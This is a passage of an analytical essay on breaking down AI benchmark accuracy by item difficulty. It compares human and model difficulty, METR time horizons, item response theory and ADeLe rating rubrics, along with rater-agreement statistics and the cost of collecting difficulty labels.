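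That conclusion is stronger than most of their evidence supports. Nobody had to attempt an item or judge its difficulty to determine its question length, answer length or school grade. Answer length also doesn't determine how hard an item is for a person or a model. The fairest test in the study used school science questions that experts had rated as easy, medium or hard, and it found a positive but weak correlation.

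*RIDE* (2025) ran 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions with difficulty levels on a scale designed for human competitors. The correlation between those levels and how difficult the questions were for the models was 0.34, close to the figures for the German exams. Agreement may be better for whole tasks than for single items. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores across 19 combinations of task and language, although that is too few for a precise estimate.

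*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of earlier studies in which models graded students' short answers, found no reliable link between human difficulty and model errors. "Hard for humans" here meant that human graders disagreed with each other. Graders often disagree because the marking instructions are vague, and disagreement of that kind does little to predict which answers a model will misgrade.

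A weak item-level correlation between human difficulty and model errors doesn't rule out a useful breakdown. Each row of the table averages over many items, so much of the variation between them cancels out. In the second German examination, the correlation was only 0.33, but error rates were about twice as high on the hardest items.

Model difficulty predicts other models' accuracy better than human difficulty does. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten groups by model difficulty and tested a newer family of models whose results had not been used to calculate it. The newer models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. But users can't tell by looking at a task whether thousands of models would fail it, whereas they can at least partly judge how hard it would be for humans before they decide whether to trust an answer.

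### Telling bad labels from a real difference

When accuracy doesn't fall from easy to hard, either the difficulty labels are poor or the model differs from people. The model's results can't show which, because either would produce the same curve. A developer who discarded every set of labels that its model's accuracy didn't follow would publish only falling curves, misleading readers into concluding that the model always fails where people expect it to.

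The developer can separate the explanations by testing the labels on people. It gives a sample of items from each level to people similar to the intended users, without showing them the labels, and scores their answers by the same rules as the model's. There are four possible results.

| | Model's accuracy falls from easy to hard | Model's accuracy doesn't fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People's accuracy falls** | The labels work, and the model tends to fail where people do | The labels work, and the model differs from people |
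| **People's accuracy doesn't fall** | The labels reflect something that is hard for the model but not for people | The labels don't measure difficulty, so the curve can't show whether the model differs from people |

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared experts' difficulty labels for mathematics word problems with the results of American students in a national assessment. At several grade levels, students did consistently better on the problems labelled easy than on those labelled hard. If a model were equally accurate on both sets of problems, inaccurate labels could not explain it.

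Using models in place of students would be cheaper, but how well it works depends on the method. In the same study, when GPT-4o directly estimated what percentage of students would solve each problem, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.15 with the real percentages. When models instead answered the problems as simulated students, the correlations were roughly 0.75 to 0.82. But *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models told to act as weaker students couldn't imitate their limited knowledge, and that larger models tended to agree with each other while being wrong about the students. Its prompts included no examples of real students' mistakes, which might have helped. A developer using simulated students would still need some results from real people to know whether to trust the simulation.

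The German exams pass the test automatically because student results define the difficulty groups. The Dutch puzzles pass too, although three attempts per item give only a rough measure. Poor labels therefore can't explain the weak relationship between human difficulty and model errors in the German data, which reflects a real difference between students and models.

For the Indian financial questions, the evidence slightly suggests that the labels are poor. A second annotator answered 180 of the questions without seeing the reference answers, and a person with no background in finance or law answered 60 of the medium and hard ones. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* reports these results by type of task and not by difficulty level, so they don't settle the matter. The non-specialist correctly answered all 11 questions about interpreting a rule, but only 9 of the 16 that required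 calculation. Calculation was also the models' worst task, with an average of 67%. One person's answers are weak evidence, but the person and the models were both weak at calculation, and the labels didn't reflect this. For the Arabic questions, there are no human scores by level, so either explanation could be right.

This test treats the labels as a measure of observed difficulty. If they are only meant to record how hard an item looks, they should be checked against the judgments of other people seeing the item for the first time, not against human accuracy. For example, the prompt about capital letters in *Humanity's First Exam* looks easy, but most of the people who tried it got it wrong. An "easy" label would still be correct in this sense, because a user would expect a model to answer the prompt correctly.

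### When a flat curve is worth reporting

Supporters of disclosure can reply that users need to know about a flat or reversed curve, at least if people check answers less when a task looks easy.

Suppose the earlier example included a third model with 90% accuracy at every difficulty level. The user who catches 10% of errors on easy items, 50% on medium and 90% on hard would miss 70 of its 100 errors, compared with about 27 for model A and 60 for model B. All three models have the same average accuracy, but the third, whose accuracy doesn't vary with difficulty, is the worst for this user.

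The reply depends on the labels being accurate, however. If items marked "easy" are no easier for people than the rest, we should expect a flat curve from any model. A user who starts checking "easy" tasks more closely because of that curve is then reacting to noise. Printing human accuracy next to the model's in each row would let readers check this.

The rows also need to be alike in other respects. In the Indian benchmark, 53 of the 62 questions about whether two passages contradict each other have the answer "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get 85% of them right. If such questions were more common among the hard items, they would raise accuracy there and could hide a real fall due to difficulty.

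Finally, the distribution of errors matters only if there are enough of them. In the first German examination, GPT-5.4 got 0.8% of the questions students found hardest wrong, and 0.5% of the others. The rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and a user with similar questions would mainly want to know that both are below 1%. The breakdown matters more when the error rate on easy items is high enough to change what people check, as in the example with 10%.

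Even when a difficulty breakdown meets all these conditions, another breakdown may be more useful. The first German examination also has 520 items with images. Images made little difference to students, who got 36% of these items wrong, compared with 29% of the text-only items. From text-only to image items, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 0.7% to 17.5%, GPT-5.4's from 0.5% to 7.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.4% to 2.7%. A hospital that saw only how these models did on the students' hardest text questions would not learn how much worse they did on questions with images.

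## Choosing a measure of difficulty

Few benchmarks come with student results like those of the German medical exams, so a developer who wants to publish a difficulty breakdown has to decide what "easy" means and where to get the labels. The choice affects both the cost and the usefulness of the breakdown, because accurate labels can still measure a different kind of difficulty from the one readers care about.

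### Judgments by lay people and experts

The most direct method is to show people an item and ask how likely someone is to fail it, as Zhou and colleagues did when they calibrated their difficulty scale. This measures how hard the item looks, so it fits the argument about surprising errors better than any other measure.

The method needs raters who resemble the intended users and see each item without its answer. It also needs a carefully worded question, because "Would you get this right?", "What share of people would get this right?" and "Would an AI model get this right?" can have different answers for the same item. The question about the model is closest to what a user wants to know, but people's expectations of models change as models improve, so those labels would soon be out of date. Expectations of other people are probably more stable.

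Lay judgments of difficulty stop being useful on specialist material. A problem from the first year of a mathematics degree and a problem from current research both look impossible to most people, so both would be classed as hard unless an expert rated them.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, has labels of this kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The tiers show roughly how much training a problem calls for, but not whether it is easy in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours. Because Tier 1 is easy only by the standards of this benchmark, a developer who relabelled it "easy" in a model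 report would mislead almost every reader.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, already reports FrontierMath results by difficulty tier. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. Those scores are from the first version of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model can't be marked fairly on a faulty problem, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 50% to 38% reflected difficulty. Tier 4 also had only 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 it didn't, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

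Even carefully proofread expert labels can also fail to reflect what makes a problem hard for a model. Experts grade a problem by the knowledge it requires, but a model may have that knowledge and still fail for another reason, such as misreading a diagram.

### Failure rates from examinations

An examination board can count how many candidates got each question wrong instead of having people judge its difficulty. This measure, called observed difficulty, is narrower than it seems because it covers only people who prepared for that exam and sat it under exam conditions.

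An exam question's failure rate depends partly on what candidates have studied. A question about a rare disease can have a low failure rate because every revision course covers it, while a practical question about what to do next with a patient is hard for people who have never worked on a ward. Experienced doctors might well find the rare disease question harder. Candidates also have limited time and usually can't look anything up, whereas people who use a model at work can.

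The larger obstacle to measuring difficulty by human exam results is that they are unavailable for many tasks. Someone has to have set an exam, kept the results for every question and be willing to share them. Such results cover medicine, law and school subjects reasonably well, but not tasks like summarizing a meeting or tidying up a spreadsheet, which have no national exam. A developer can pay people to attempt these tasks, but usually gets a handful of attempts per item instead of thousands.

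### The time a skilled person needs

For long tasks, the human failure rate isn't very informative, because most professionals will finish if they keep going. Software benchmarks therefore often measure difficulty by how long the work takes.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known example. It consists of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in open-source software. When OpenAI released it in August 2024, it also published professional developers' time estimates, which let anyone split the results by difficulty. The "easy" subset had 196 tasks that the annotators thought would take less than 15 minutes, and the "hard" subset had 45 that they thought would take more than an hour. Epoch AI points out that the estimates were for an experienced engineer who already knew the code, and that the annotators expected only three tasks to take more than four hours.

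Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published 88 models' success rates in each of these time bands. The proposal asks developers for the same sort of table. The models differed most clearly on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, which the overall score would not have shown.

The benchmark has since lost its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had appeared in models' training data. The time bands were as good as before, but a model trained on a fix can reproduce it however long a person would need, so accuracy broken down by those bands can be misleading.

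The SWE-bench annotators estimated how long tasks would take without doing them, so their time bands are a form of judged difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly times people doing the tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

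METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

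P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on a one-hour task, because log 4 − log 1 is 1.386, exp(−1.386) is 0.25, and 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

A difficulty breakdown would need only the human times, not the horizon, which describes the model. Those times are rough. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four when an expert or researcher had to estimate the time. A task that one person finished in 30 minutes could therefore be a 10-minute task or a 90-minute one, and with band edges at 15 minutes and an hour, it could belong in any of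 the three bands. Averaging several attempts helps, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have only an expert's estimate, because METR couldn't obtain valid timings.

METR also leaves out failed attempts, since people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. If most people fail a task, its time comes only from the few who succeeded, so it looks easier than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. These human times are therefore much better for measuring a trend than for assigning a particular task to a difficulty level.

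Even when human time is measured perfectly, a task's difficulty for a model might not be proportional to its length. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared that with the time humans took. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If a report gave separate accuracies for 5-minute and 25-minute tasks, they would probably be similar.

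Model success varies even more between individual tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People needed similar amounts of time for all of these tasks, so something other than length determined which ones the model could do.

One option is to separate tasks by kind of work as well as by how long they take people. METR (2026) reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If a report combined these tasks in a row labelled "under one hour", the accuracy in that row would depend mostly on how many of each kind the benchmark contained. METR also cites a case in which OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance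 software jobs and a model's success, although price should reflect the hours involved.

One of METR's own checks provides a good argument for reporting a table of success rates by time band instead of a single horizon. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. The table would have shown the improvement as a higher success rate in its top row.

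However, the easy rows would need many tasks. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each time band, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

At the other end of the scale, the tasks in METR's suite had become too short by 2026, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the difficulty of measuring newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Hours are a poor measure of that task's difficulty, because someone without the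 judgment to design a good evaluation won't produce one by spending longer on it.

Most jobs contain some work of that kind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that an hour of tidy, self-contained test work is easier for a model than an hour of ordinary work. But it is one commentator's calculation across different sets of tasks, so it doesn't show that METR timed its tasks wrongly.

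### Features of the item

A developer can calculate difficulty from features of the item, with almost no human involvement. For addition, Zhou and colleagues counted carries. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) mentions other examples, such as word and sentence length for texts and the amount of clutter in an image. Once someone has chosen the feature, labelling a million items costs almost nothing, and anyone can check the labels.

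A feature measures how much of a property an item has. The developer hopes that the property tracks difficulty, but it often doesn't for particular items. Adding 1 to 99,999 takes five carries, while 44,444 + 33,333 takes none, but most people would find the first sum easier. A feature that tracks difficulty on one task also may not track it on another, as Kordi and colleagues' results for reasoning steps showed.

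Features are most useful for extending human judgments. A developer can have people rate a few hundred items, find the feature that best predicts the ratings, and use it to estimate the difficulty of the rest of the benchmark. This works only if the remaining items resemble the rated ones.

### Difficulty estimated from models' results

All of these measures can label an item without running a single model. Item response theory starts from the models' results instead. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe the data it needs as a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. The common two-parameter version assumes that the chance of a right answer is:

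P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ (theta) is the model's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a model with an ability of 2 and an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, the exponent is −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is 0.223, the chance of a right answer is 1/1.223, or 82%. If the item's discrimination were 0.5, the chance would be 62%.

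The values of θ, *a* and *b* are estimated by finding those that make the whole table of right and wrong answers most probable. METR's curve has the same shape, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while users of item response theory infer it from which models failed each question.

*BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in September 2026, uses the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It allows for several abilities per model instead of one, and it found two main ones, general reasoning and safety, without any information about what each benchmark was for. BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. One BBQ question involves a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model can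 get it wrong just by losing track of who is who.

An item can be easy in one respect and hard in another, and for some items human difficulty labels may not make sense. HarmBench, for example, includes a request to write a phishing email. The right response is to refuse, and it would be odd to ask raters how difficult they would find refusing. Models also fail some items more often as they improve. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and counts refusing or not knowing as success, and Ai2 found that models with stronger reasoning scored lower on it. A developer who sorted those questions by one general difficulty score would get a confusing table.

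The estimates also depend on which models are in the table. Suppose three of ten older models miss a question about a picture and eight miss a question about tax law. Among ten newer models, three still miss the picture question but only one misses the tax question. The tax question is then the harder of the two if difficulty is estimated from the older models, but the easier if it is estimated from the newer ones.

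This happens because models improve unevenly. If a simple form of the formula, with the same discrimination for every item, described all the models correctly, the gap in difficulty between two items would be the same whichever models took the test. In the example, the gap changes because the newer models got better at tax but not at pictures. Even when the order of the items holds, the scale can move. Developers usually set it relative to the average model in the table, so adding stronger models makes every item look easier. If every model gets an item right, the results give only an upper limit on its difficulty, an increasingly common problem with the easy items a breakdown is meant to cover.

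Two developers who used different sets of models would therefore publish tables that a buyer couldn't compare. They could agree on one fixed set, but it would become outdated.

The more basic problem for users is that the calculation doesn't use the item's content. Someone with a new task can't look up its *b*, because no set of models has attempted it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to solve this by training a second program to predict an item's difficulty from its features. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the estimated difficulties for recognizing printed letters, but the results were poor for film reviews, the only text they tested. Better predictors may exist by now, but the user would have to run even a perfect one, and it wouldn't change what a person expects on reading the task.

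### Whose difficulty counts

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define difficulty relative to a reference population, which can be a group of people or AI systems. A developer that chooses people then has to decide which people to include.

An accountant and a client need different warnings about the same model error on a tax question. The question can be routine for the accountant, who wouldn't expect the model to get it wrong but may well spot the mistake if it does. It can also baffle the client, who doesn't know how hard it is and so wouldn't be surprised by a mistake, but probably couldn't spot it either.

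The choice of who judges difficulty can also change the reported error rates. For example, a model might get 10 of 100 tax questions wrong. Accountants consider 70 of the questions easy, and the model gets 7 of those wrong, so their table shows a 10% error rate on easy questions. Clients consider only 10 easy, and the model gets all of those right, so their table shows 0%. Both tables are correct, but a developer who could pick the population after seeing the results would have a strong reason to pick the clients, and a reader who saw only the word "easy" wouldn't know whose judgment it reflected.

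"Skilled professional" is also an imprecise standard. The SWE-bench annotators imagined an engineer who knew the code, whereas METR says its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An established member of the team might need much less time. Human times also depend on the tools people use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* bases its times on a median AI researcher working without AI, but METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same task gets a shorter time and the model a shorter horizon. As AI tools become normal at work, labels based on unaided people will reflect how fewer and fewer users work.

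Before running the model, a developer should therefore name the population, including its training, tools and familiarity with the material. For a general chatbot, lay users are the natural choice, since nobody else will be checking most of its answers. For a product sold to accountants, the population should be accountants. A developer with both kinds of customer could label the same items twice, which would require a second round of ratings.

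| Purpose | Most suitable measure | Reference population | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning users about surprising errors | Expected failure, as lay people judge it | People like the product's users | Specialist items all look hard |
| Helping experts decide what to check | Expert labels, or failure rates from professional exams where they exist | The profession that will review the answers | An answer that is hard to produce may be easy to check, or the reverse |
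| Comparing models | Model difficulty from item response theory | A fixed set of models that excludes the ones under comparison | The labels age, and users can't apply them to new tasks |
| Forecasting which work AI could automate | Time a skilled person needs | People who do the work now, with their usual tools | Test tasks are tidier than real work |

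## Collecting the ratings and what they cost

Once a developer has decided whose difficulty counts, someone has to write a rubric, draw a sample of items, have several people rate each one independently, settle their disagreements and publish how closely they agreed.

The best-documented example is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates each item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales instead of giving it a single difficulty score. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. The 16,108 items, drawn from 20 benchmarks, required 289,944 ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced all of them, and people checked 900.

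### Writing the rubric

A rubric defines each level so that two raters who choose "3" mean the same thing. Each ADeLe rubric describes an ability and each of its levels, with three example items, or anchors, per level. A rater can then place a new item at level 3, for example, if it is harder than the anchors at level 2 and easier than those at level 4.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a version of the paper in *Nature* under the same title. Its supplement also has a rubric for overall difficulty, which is closer to what a breakdown needs. Naming the capital of France is level 1, finding all the vowels in a sentence is level 2, and working out how long a doubling colony of bacteria takes to grow a hundredfold is level 3. Watching four airport video feeds at once and spotting brief, subtle changes is level 5.

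The levels on ADeLe's 18 scales are also meant to correspond to how many people could solve an item. From education statistics, the researchers estimated that about one person in 10 can solve a level 2 knowledge question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question, and used this as a rule of thumb for every scale. They didn't test these estimates by having people attempt the items, and some examples make them look doubtful. Both GPT-4o and the human raters gave level 2 to a question that asks for the new length of a picture, 4 cm wide and 6 cm long, after it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. Surely far more than a tenth of adults can work that out. So raters can apply a rubric consistently even if its levels don't match the intended failure rates.

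A rubric may not make the labels better at predicting model errors either. The researchers had GPT-4o rate overall difficulty twice, once with the rubric and once with only a request to rate the item's difficulty from 1 to 5. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ratings made without the rubric predicted models' successes and failures slightly better (0.729) than those made with it (0.704). All the ADeLe scales together reached 0.838. But anchor examples may help human raters more than they help GPT-4o. Readers also need the examples to understand what a row labelled "level 2" means.

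### Drawing the sample and rating it

For a breakdown, the developer can draw items at random from the benchmark. The human check of ADeLe instead used 50 random items for each scale, with at least three at each level so that rare levels were included. That is sensible for testing a rubric, but it makes the overall agreement depend partly on the mix of levels the researchers chose.

ADeLe's choice of benchmarks would suit a difficulty breakdown less well. ADeLe left out any benchmark on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored 75% or more, to avoid too many trivial items. But a developer needs many easy items to measure the error rate on them precisely.

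Developers should also look for faulty items before paying anyone to rate them. The researchers started with 21,996 items and dropped about 16% because GPT-4o gave them the lowest score for clarity, objectivity or the accuracy of the answer key. Later they dropped about 12% of the remainder because two model graders didn't clearly agree on whether an answer was right. This cleaning is cheap but crude. When a person reviewed 50 items with suspect answer keys, the reviewer agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about 62%. If hard items are more likely to look faulty, cleaning also leaves the hard row with fewer items than it should have.

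Five people rated the items, with three rating each item independently. They then met to settle their differences by the Delphi method, a structured way of reaching a consensus. If the highest and lowest ratings for an item were two or more levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating, which always existed because at least two of three ratings must match when they differ by at most one level.

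The meetings showed why people had disagreed. Some raters, mainly those who don't use English day to day, had misread a term. Some items required knowledge the raters didn't have, and cultural background affected how they scored others. In a few cases raters couldn't explain their own scores afterwards, possibly because they had been tired.

Discussion among raters is useful for correcting a misread term, but it isn't appropriate when the labels are meant to record how hard an item looks to ordinary users. It replaces first impressions with an argued position, and users decide whether to trust an answer without discussing it first. For these labels, a developer should keep the independent ratings and use the median. The developer should also publish the spread, because lay raters who give an item 1, 3 and 4 may each be right about how hard they would find it.

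All five ADeLe raters co-wrote the paper. They knew what the rubrics were meant to capture, so they probably agreed with each other more than outsiders would. They also don't represent the public well, although that matters less for rating what an item demands than for rating how hard it looks.

### Measuring agreement

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement with an index called r_WG. It compares the spread of the ratings for an item with the spread that random ratings would have:

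r_WG = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1)/12)

Here *s*² is the variance of the ratings and *A* is the number of levels. The term (A² − 1)/12 is the variance we would expect if raters chose every level equally often, which is 2.92 for six levels. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0.33, so r_WG is 1 − 0.33/2.92, or 0.89. Ratings of 1, 3 and 4 have a variance of 2.33, so r_WG is 0.20. Researchers generally consider a score above 0.7 good.

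Agreement among the five raters before their meeting averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences to 0.91 for three other scales. Agreement between their final consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86. The *Nature* supplement gives the same figures. One passage of the 2025 version calls the 0.86 a rank correlation, but its methods section and the supplement label it r_WG. Unlike a rank correlation, r_WG can't show whether people and GPT-4o put the items in a similar order.

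The 0.83 comes from comparing individual raters with each other, while the 0.86 comes from comparing GPT-4o with a consensus, which contains fewer individual mistakes. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o rates more reliably than a person.

An average r_WG of 0.86 is also less impressive than it sounds. The formula gives a score of 0.83 to two ratings one level apart and 0.31 to two ratings two levels apart. GPT-4o could therefore reach 0.86 by matching the consensus on 80% of items and missing by two levels on the rest, or by matching on only 18% and missing by one level on the rest. These two patterns would put very different items in the wrong row of a three-row breakdown.

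The index doesn't show the direction of the errors either. According to the supplement, GPT-4o rated none of the 900 checked items two or more levels below the human consensus, so all its large errors were overestimates. On the scale for applied sciences, such as medicine and law, people gave 22 items level 0. GPT-4o also gave 12 of those level 0 but rated the other 10 higher, including a question about the results of fertilization, which it rated level 4. A developer using a rater like this would put some easy items in harder rows.

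The most serious limitation of r_WG is that it ignores whether the items differ from one another. If three raters put every item at level 1, they get a perfect score, but nobody could use their labels to sort the benchmark. If two raters each pick 10% of the items at random for level 2 and put the rest at level 1, they will agree on 82% of the items and be one level apart on the others, for an average r_WG of 0.97.

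Weighted kappa, a second statistic, exposes this:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

In its most common form, D_observed is the average squared gap between two raters' levels for the same item. D_chance is the average squared gap when the same ratings are paired at random. For the two raters who choose at random, both averages are 0.18, so kappa is 0.

On the spatial reasoning scale, for example, people and GPT-4o both gave level 0 to 29 of the 50 items, which involved no spatial reasoning. Agreement on the whole scale was 0.89, but if those 29 items each score 1 for perfect agreement, the other 21 must average about 0.74, which is lower than if GPT-4o had been exactly one level off on every one.

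For three or more raters, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between items. If the variance between items is 1.5 and the variance among raters of the same item is 0.5, it is 1.5/2, or 0.75. It also helps a developer decide how many raters to hire. If one person's ratings have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of:

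kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, three raters give a reliability of 0.75 and five give 0.83, so the fourth and fifth raters add much less than the second and third.

Kappa and the intraclass correlation have the opposite weakness to r_WG. They can be low on a benchmark where nearly every item is easy, even though the raters rarely differ by more than one level. A developer should therefore publish r_WG with one of them, or release the individual ratings so that anyone can calculate all three.

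### Hours and money

Rating 50 items on one ADeLe scale usually took 30 to 60 minutes, or roughly a minute per item. At that pace, three people could each rate the same 500 items once for difficulty in a combined 15 to 30 hours. One person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all 289,944 ADeLe ratings, or one and a half to just over three years of full-time work.

The table compares this with having people solve the items, assuming five minutes per attempt. Hours are a better guide than dollars because pay differs so much between lay raters and specialists. The $50 an hour in the last column is only an illustration.

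| Work | Ratings or attempts | Hours | Cost at $50 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people rate each of 500 items once | 1,500 | 15–30 | $750–$1,500 |
| Five people solve each of 90 items | 450 | 38 | $1,900 |
| Twenty people solve each of 500 items | 10,000 | 833 | $42,000 |
| One person rates 16,108 items on 18 scales | 289,944 | 2,900–5,800 | $145,000–$290,000 |

The estimate in the first row is probably too low for most developers. The ADeLe raters already knew the rubrics, whereas new raters would need training, and the estimate leaves out recruitment and the consensus meeting. Some items also take much longer to read, such as a software issue with the code it refers to. But even if the true cost were five times as high, a developer could label 20 benchmarks for $75,000 to $150,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Benchmark makers could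 also collect the ratings once and share them with every developer.

Cost is therefore a weak objection to a breakdown by judged difficulty, but a much stronger one to a breakdown by how many people fail each item. Measuring failure rates takes many people, because even with 20 per item, an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. The hours also rise quickly for specialist material. If a research-level mathematics problem takes four hours, three attempts at each of 100 problems would take 1,200 hours, and few mathematicians would do it for $50 an hour.

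A reasonable compromise is to rate every item but have people solve only a sample, as in the table's second row. The developer picks 30 items from each of three levels and has five people attempt each one, which gives 150 answers per level. If the answers were independent, that would measure people's accuracy at each level to within about 8 percentage points. In practice the estimate is somewhat less precise, because answers to the same item tend to be alike. Five people per item are too few to measure how hard any one item is, but the sample is large enough to test the labels as a whole.

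### Using models as raters

A model can do the rating for far less money, if its ratings are good enough. The researchers capped GPT-4o's output at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per rating, so all the ADeLe ratings took at most 290 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the output would cost no more than $2,900. Processing the rubrics and items would cost extra.

ADeLe provides some evidence that they are. Average agreement with the human consensus was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, also reports that comparing a task's ratings with a model's profile predicts success or failure with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

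However, GPT-4o's ratings weren't entirely stable. The researchers shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't affect what the questions demand, and had GPT-4o rate them again. The new ratings had an r_WG of 0.92 with the old ones, which the researchers call near-perfect. The formula would give the same value if about half the ratings had moved by one level, or about one in eight by two levels.

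More importantly, none of these checks compared the ratings with how often people fail the items. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) did, with less encouraging results. It had models predict the difficulty levels of items from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, with a weighted kappa of 0.578, which is well above chance but far from reliable. All the language models struggled to label hard items, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The study warns that as models become more capable, they may treat most items as easy.

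That seems to contradict the ADeLe results, in which the stronger models agreed better with people. A difference between the two tasks may explain this. To apply an ADeLe rubric, a model has to identify what an item requires, such as undergraduate chemistry. To predict difficulty, it has to estimate how someone who lacks one of its abilities would do, and this may get harder as the model improves.

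A rater that leans towards "easy" can badly distort a breakdown. Suppose a model rater labels half the medium and half the hard items in the two-model example as easy, and the mislabeled items are typical of their groups. The easy row then has 800 items instead of 600, and model A's errors there rise from 6 to 53, so its error rate rises from 1% to 6.6%. Model B's error rate rises only from 8% to 9.3%. The buyer with routine work would see two fairly similar models, although A is really one eighth as likely as B to fail on easy items.

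Models aren't much better at judging which problems they will find hard. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, had 38 models answer 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and separately rate their difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving them. If the models judged difficulty well, their ratings would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, but the correlation was only −0.185. Models got about 67% right in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the next and 38% in the hardest, so they could recognize the hardest problems but couldn't rank the rest well. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem lowered accuracy by 12 points, yet the models rated those versions slightly easier, if anything.

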